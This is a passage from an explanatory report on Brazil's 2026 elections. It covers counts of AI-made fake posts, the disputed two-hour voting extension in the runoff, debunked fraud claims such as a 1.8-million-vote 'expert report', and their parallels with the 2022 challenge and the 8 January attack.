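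If a second team had searched independently over the same weeks, researchers could at least estimate how many public posts Lupa missed. Suppose the second team had found 400 AI-made posts, 200 of which were also among Lupa's 920. Lupa would then have caught half of the second team's posts, which suggests a total of about 920 / 0.5 = 1,840. The true figure would probably be higher, because both teams would tend to find viral posts and miss obscure ones. Researchers can't use the observatory's published count for this estimate, because it stops on the day Lupa's begins.

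The count is weakest for WhatsApp because Lupa collected only the messaging-app items it could see or that people showed it. A video listed once in the tracker may have reached ten family groups or ten thousand. Like DFRLab's count in 2024, Lupa's probably also missed the most convincing fakes.

View counts are a better measure of influence than post counts, but they are also misleading. More than 158 million Brazilians were eligible to vote, according to ITS Rio. If each of the 7.4 million TikTok views of the AI voters' videos had come from a different voter, the videos would have reached less than 5% of the electorate. Some people watched several times, and others scrolled past after a second. Many probably already agreed with what they saw, because recommendation systems tend to show people more of what they like.

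Reach also depends on the platforms' decisions and mistakes. After the first round, Meta admitted that technical problems had limited the reach of Lula's campaign on Instagram and Facebook. Such a fault could matter more than a fake with a few thousand views, but a count of AI content would not include it.

None of the 2026 counts measured whether people believed the posts or voted differently because of them. The 2022 experiment on WhatsApp media is a reason for caution about assuming an effect, since participants who saw fewer rumours did not become better at judging them. AI characters might work differently, because they build an audience over months and mostly express opinions. They are worth testing in a separate experiment, with outcomes such as how popular people think a candidate is.

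### Falsehoods that need no AI

Lupa's other work suggests that the use of AI in fake content was growing quickly before the campaign. Agência Brasil's *AI-created fake content in Brazil more than triples from 2024 to 2025* (2026) reports that Lupa found a 308% increase in AI-made fake content, roughly a quadrupling, even though 2025 had no elections. In April 2026, *AI accelerates misinformation, threatens democracies, survey warns* (Ferreira, 2026) described another Lupa study, of 1,294 fact-checks in at least ten languages. Fact-checks cover only what checkers notice and choose to check, so growing interest in AI could explain some of the 2025 rise, but probably not all of it.

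Yet Lupa found, in a report on its first ten years of fact-checking, that exaggeration and omission remained common in politicians' own statements. A candidate can quote a real unemployment figure without giving the year, or claim credit for a road that a predecessor built. Because the candidate really said these things and the recording is genuine, neither AI labels nor the deepfake ban apply, and detection software would correctly find no manipulation.

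Unlike most deepfakes, these statements also come from someone voters already know, reach people through debates and television news as well as WhatsApp, and are often partly true. Fact-checkers have to explain what a partly true statement leaves out, which takes longer than showing that a street cleaner doesn't exist. If newsrooms move too many people from checking speeches to looking for AI-made posts, candidates will find it easier to mislead voters with their own statements.

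## Fraud claims after the runoff of October 2026

Lula won the runoff on 25 October 2026 with 51.79% of the valid votes to Flávio Bolsonaro's 48.21%, a lead of 4,430,191 votes. Flávio refused to accept the result because a Supreme Court judge had extended voting by two hours. Lawyers disagreed about whether the extension was legal. Many posts claimed that it had let somebody add votes for Lula. There is no evidence for this, and the machines recorded 34,393 votes after the normal closing time of 17:00, less than 1% of Lula's lead.

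### The extra two hours

During the day, voters in several cities reported that buses were missing. Projeto Comprova's *Votos registrados após as 17h representaram 0,03% do total* (2026) reports that the regional electoral court in Bahia ordered the arrest of Salvador's transport secretary over the reduced service. In São Paulo, a researcher at the Cebrap research centre calculated that about 3,200 fewer buses ran that Sunday than on the Friday before, a drop of 31.4%. Friday is the right benchmark for that Sunday because the Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that cities must offer free transport on election days at roughly weekday frequency.

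Both campaigns asked the electoral court for more time. Lula's cited the buses, while Flávio's cited storms, floods and power cuts in five southern and south-eastern states. Events then moved quickly:

1. At 15:46, after more than two hours without a decision from the electoral court, Lula's campaign asked the Supreme Court to extend voting in Bahia.
2. At about 17:00, Judge Cristiano Zanin of the Supreme Court extended voting across the country until 19:00.
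3. At 17:49, the electoral court's president, Kassio Nunes Marques, sent the formal instruction to the regional courts.
4. Zanin clarified that the order covered only polling stations that were still open because voters were queuing. Those that had closed were not to reopen.

Flávio's supporters often left out that his own campaign had asked for an extension. But his campaign wanted one only in places hit by the rain, and Zanin acted on the request from Lula's campaign, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Decisão de Zanin, endosso de Kassio e contestação de Flávio* (2026). Zanin was also easy to attack because he had been Lula's defence lawyer before Lula appointed him to the court in 2023. However, the Supreme Court had assigned him the case by lot, and Nunes Marques, whom Jair Bolsonaro had appointed, endorsed the decision.

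The order came too late to help many people. Every election has some late votes because anyone in the queue at 17:00 can still vote, as the TSE explained in August in *Conheça os procedimentos que garantem o encerramento seguro das eleições* (2026). According to Gemin (2026), in *TSE*, most of the late votes came in the first five minutes after 17:00. Those voters were almost certainly already in the queue. The extension therefore added at most about 17,000 votes, and probably far fewer.

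### The legal dispute

Flávio announced that he would ask the courts to annul the election, arguing that the extension treated voters unequally, according to Senado Notícias' *Flávio Bolsonaro contesta resultado da eleição e anuncia pedido de anulação* (2026). The criticism is fair, because someone who arrived at 17:30 could vote if the polling station still had a queue, but not if the staff had already closed it. The electoral authorities admitted that the change had caused difficulties and said that nothing like it had happened before, as Europa Press' *Flávio Bolsonaro rechaza los resultados electorales y anuncia que pedirá la anulación* (2026) reports.

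Electoral prosecutors also opposed the extension. They argued that the legal voting hours should stand and that the authorities should instead investigate whoever was responsible for the transport failures. But Capoccia reports that their opinion reached the electoral court after Zanin had decided.

Some lawyers who spoke to the BBC thought that the order had no legal basis and that the dispute could lead to an annulment. According to Capoccia, they argue that the Electoral Code voids the vote at a polling station if it takes place outside the official hours, and that the court must call a new election within 20 to 40 days if such problems affect more than half of the country's votes.

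The second step fails because too few machines stayed open late. Balduino (2026), in *TSE contabiliza 34,3 mil votos após as 17h no 2º turno*, reports that 24,268 of more than 473,000 machines were still open after 17:10, or about 5%. If a court threw out every vote on those machines, including those cast in the morning, it would remove some 6.4 million votes at the national average of about 262 valid votes per machine. That is far less than half of all valid votes, and it would erase Lula's lead only if he had won about 85% of the discarded votes.

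Other electoral lawyers told the legal news site Consultor Jurídico that a general annulment was unviable. Vieira (2026), in *De questionamento da votação e incitação a um golpe a mentiras*, summarises their view that a challenger would have to show which polling stations had irregularities and how these affected the result. Zanin's order may have been legally weak and was certainly badly timed, but a court could agree with both criticisms and still let the result stand.

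Flávio's campaign challenged the extension in court on 26 October (Manfrin, *Flávio Bolsonaro contesta eleição no STF após decisão de Cristiano Zanin*, 2026). Members of the electoral court expected the challenge to fail because the extension had not changed the outcome (Imirante, *Ministros do TSE avaliam que pedido de Flávio Bolsonaro para anular eleição*, 2026). His own party, the PL, accepted the defeat. No court appears to have granted an annulment by early December.

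### What the false claims got wrong

Most of the popular claims started from something that had really happened.

| Claim | What was true | What was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Officials added votes after the polls closed | Some polling stations stayed open past 17:00 | The machine's sealed software does not accept votes after it has printed its totals |
| The extension gave Lula 1.8 million votes | Some people voted during the extension | The official count is 34,393 |
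| Flávio was winning at 17:00 | Machines closed at different times | Nobody can know who was ahead at 17:00 |
| Brazil copied Venezuela's election of 2015 | Venezuela also extended voting that year | No party there had asked for it, and the opposition won anyway |

None of these claims needed AI, because they could rely on a real court order.

The official number itself caused some confusion. Meio News' *TSE aponta que 35 mil votos foram registrados após as 17h* (2026), published on the morning after the vote, gave 35,521. The electoral court's later count was 34,393, and its own announcement uses 17:00 as the cut-off. A heading in Vieira's article puts about 35,000 votes after 19:00, which is wrong. Balduino gives the breakdown:

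| Time of vote | Votes |
|---|---|
| 17:00 to 18:00 | 32,399 |
| 18:00 to 19:00 | 1,981 |
| After 19:00 | 13 |
| Total | 34,393 |

That is 0.027% of all votes cast. If all of them had gone to Lula and a court had removed them, his share would have fallen from 51.79% to 51.77%.

There is also little reason to think the late votes favoured Lula. *Cerca de 34 mil votos, o equivalente a 0,03% do total* (Marcelino, 2026) found that late votes made up the largest share of the vote in Rondônia, Roraima and the Federal District, where Flávio got his best results. The late voters may have differed from their neighbours, so this doesn't prove that they chose Flávio, but it makes a scheme to help Lula less plausible.

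Lula won the runoff three weeks after Flávio had come first, which may have made some people suspicious. The reversal has an ordinary explanation in how other voters chose between the two finalists. Schreiber (2026), in *A vitória de Lula explicada matematicamente*, concludes from the vote totals that Lula attracted most of those who had backed eliminated candidates, or no one, in the first round.

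### The "independent expert report"

The most elaborate claim came in an "independent expert report" (*Relatório Pericial Independente*) that spread on social media in the week after the vote. It attributed 1.8 million votes to the extension, more than 50 times the official number. Girotto (2026), in *Relatório aponta fraude nas eleições, mas distorce dados do TSE*, found that the document distorted the electoral court's data.

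Even if all 1.8 million votes had gone to Lula and a court had thrown them out, he would still have won by about 2.6 million.

The figure is also implausible. It would mean an average of about 74 late votes on each of the 24,268 machines that were open after 17:10, more than a quarter of what an average machine received all day. Voters, staff and party observers would have noticed queues that long at thousands of polling stations. The official figure averages between one and two late votes per machine.

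Such a large number most likely comes from counting every vote on machines that closed late, instead of only the votes cast after 17:00. Each machine logs the time of every vote, so the court can count the late ones separately. Adding up all the votes on a machine that closed late would include people who voted at nine in the morning. About 7,000 average machines would be enough to produce 1.8 million votes this way. This is a guess about the method, but it would explain how someone could start from genuine data and reach a figure so far from the official one.

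A document from a US influencer, which may be the same report, seems to be based on the same confusion. According to Duarte (2026), in *Fact Check. Relatório mostra que, se urnas tivessem encerrado às 17 horas*, the document gave Flávio 52.39% of the votes on machines that had closed by 17:00, and presented Lula's win as a turnaround during the extra two hours. The Portuguese newspaper Observador, which published Duarte's check on 24 November, rated the claim wrong.

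Nobody can calculate who was ahead at 17:00. To keep votes secret, each machine stores them in random order, separately from the times in the log. An analyst can see that someone voted at 17:03 but not for whom. Anyone who publishes a result "at 17:00" must therefore have used the full totals of some machines and left out the rest.

The result then depends on which machines are counted. A polling station with few voters closes sooner than one with a long queue, and the two may be in very different neighbourhoods. The 52.39% figure also can't come from all the machines that closed on time. Even if Lula had won every vote on the 24,268 late ones, Flávio's share on the others would have been only about 50.8%, so the document must have left out many more machines.

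### How the claims spread

The fraud claims began after the first round, when people cited a brief pause in the electoral court's publication of results. The court said that the volume of data had caused an error and that the count was unaffected (Gullino, 2026, *TSE rebate alegações de fraude por interrupção na divulgação do resultado*).

On 23 October, Flávio's brother Eduardo suggested in an interview in the United States that the voting machines might be rigged, and that Flávio might have to leave Brazil if he lost. The next day, *Às vésperas do 2º turno, canais no Telegram espalham fake news* (Almeida, 2026) reported that the investigative newsroom Agência Pública had found 60 Telegram channels sharing voting-machine claims that the electoral court's rules prohibit. The channels had 891,000 subscribers in total, counting people once for each channel they followed.

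The extension gave this audience a specific event to blame. *Apoiadores de Flávio Bolsonaro questionam prorrogação da votação* (Vidotti, 2026) reports that during the count, congressman Nikolas Ferreira and the São Paulo politician Lucas Pavanato attacked Zanin's decision, while São Paulo's governor, Tarcísio de Freitas, asked for an explanation. Asking a judge to explain an unprecedented order is normal politics, but Ferreira's video suggested fraud. Lupa pointed out that the video omitted both the real transport problems and the PL's own request for more time.

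Posts on TikTok and X that linked the extension to fraud had more than 2 million views by 28 October, according to Projeto Comprova. The story also reached Italian accounts on X and religious networks, where Vieira found false claims and incitement to a coup. On 26 October, US President Donald Trump said without evidence that the election looked rigged (Girotto (2026), in *Sem provas, Trump diz que eleição no Brasil 'pareceu fraudada'*). Pérez Galindo (2026), in *Las acusaciones sin pruebas de fraude electoral en Brasil*, a fact-check by Spain's public broadcaster, named Trump, Flávio and social media accounts as spreading unproven accusations.

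Unlike the anonymous chain messages of 2018, this accusation came from well-known politicians speaking publicly, and smaller accounts then supplied the numbers. WhatsApp's forwarding caps have little effect on a claim that a president makes to reporters. None of these figures cover private WhatsApp groups, so it is unclear how much of the story's audience was there.

### Faults in the count and on social media

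Zanin's order also disrupted the count. The electoral court had begun publishing partial results at 17:00, while some people could still vote, and then suspended the tallying nationwide until voting ended. Publishing early was a mistake, because late voters could have seen who was ahead. But tallying only adds up totals that the machines have already produced, so a pause cannot change them.

Social media companies also had technical faults that temporarily hid campaign content during the election, Capoccia reports. After the first round, Meta admitted to problems that limited the reach of Lula's campaign on Instagram and Facebook, which gave the left material for its own conspiracy theory about sabotage.

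Outsiders can check an accusation against the electoral court much more easily than one against Meta, because they can compare the voting machines' printed totals with the published results. Only Meta can see how many people would have received a campaign's posts if its systems had worked properly. Its explanation may well be true, but voters can't check it.

### The fraud claims of 2022 and the attack of 8 January

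Jair Bolsonaro's supporters had used a similar method after his defeat in 2022. That November, the PL asked the electoral court to discard the runoff votes from older models of voting machine, more than half of the total, because of a faulty identification number in their logs. The party said Bolsonaro had 51.05% of the vote on the remaining machines. Fernando Cerimedo, an Argentine political consultant, had already promoted claims about the older machines in a popular livestream.

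Like the 2026 documents, the PL's argument turned a defeat into a narrow win by leaving out a large and unrepresentative part of the vote. The party did not challenge the first round, in which the same machines had elected its members of Congress. Alexandre de Moraes, then president of the electoral court, rejected the request and fined the party's coalition R$22.9 million.

Bolsonaro supporters camped outside army barracks and called for the military to intervene. On 8 January 2023, a week after Lula took office, thousands of people broke into and ransacked Congress, the Supreme Court and the presidential palace in Brasília.

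Organisers had used WhatsApp and Telegram groups to offer seats on buses to the capital and to ask for donations. Many messages invited people to "Selma's party" (*festa da Selma*), a pun on *selva*, or "jungle", which Brazilian soldiers use as a greeting. The code made the invitations look harmless to anyone searching for words like "coup" or "invasion", but many were public, so the authorities had some warning.

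The groups therefore spread a false belief and also told people who already held it where to go and how to get there. The 2022 experiment on WhatsApp media was not designed to measure this second effect. Fraud claims can be dangerous even if they barely change average opinion, because an attack like this needs very few recruits. More than 58 million people had voted for Bolsonaro, and far fewer than one in 5,000 of them went to Brasília.

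The PL had led the legal challenge in 2022, but in 2026 it accepted defeat, which left Flávio without his party's support for his main claim. The courts had also convicted Jair Bolsonaro and many of the rioters, so anyone planning another attack had good reason to expect prison. But unlike his father, Flávio had a US president who publicly questioned the result. In 2022 Joe Biden had congratulated Lula on the night of the vote.

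### Trust in the vote

Polls from around the previous election show how many people were open to such claims. In a Datafolha poll in July 2022, 79% of Brazilians trusted the voting machines at least a little and 20% did not trust them. After the attack of January 2023, about 40% of respondents to an AtlasIntel poll did not believe that Lula had received more votes than Bolsonaro.

The two figures do not reliably measure a decline, because the firms asked different questions and recruited respondents differently. Some may also have denied Lula's win to express their dislike of him. Even so, 40% is close to the share of all eligible voters who had voted for Bolsonaro, which suggests that many people judged the count by whether their candidate had won.

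Turnout in 2026 was the highest in 20 years, according to Europa Press. Voting is compulsory for most adults, and people who fear that an election will be stolen may be especially keen to vote, so the high turnout is not evidence of trust.
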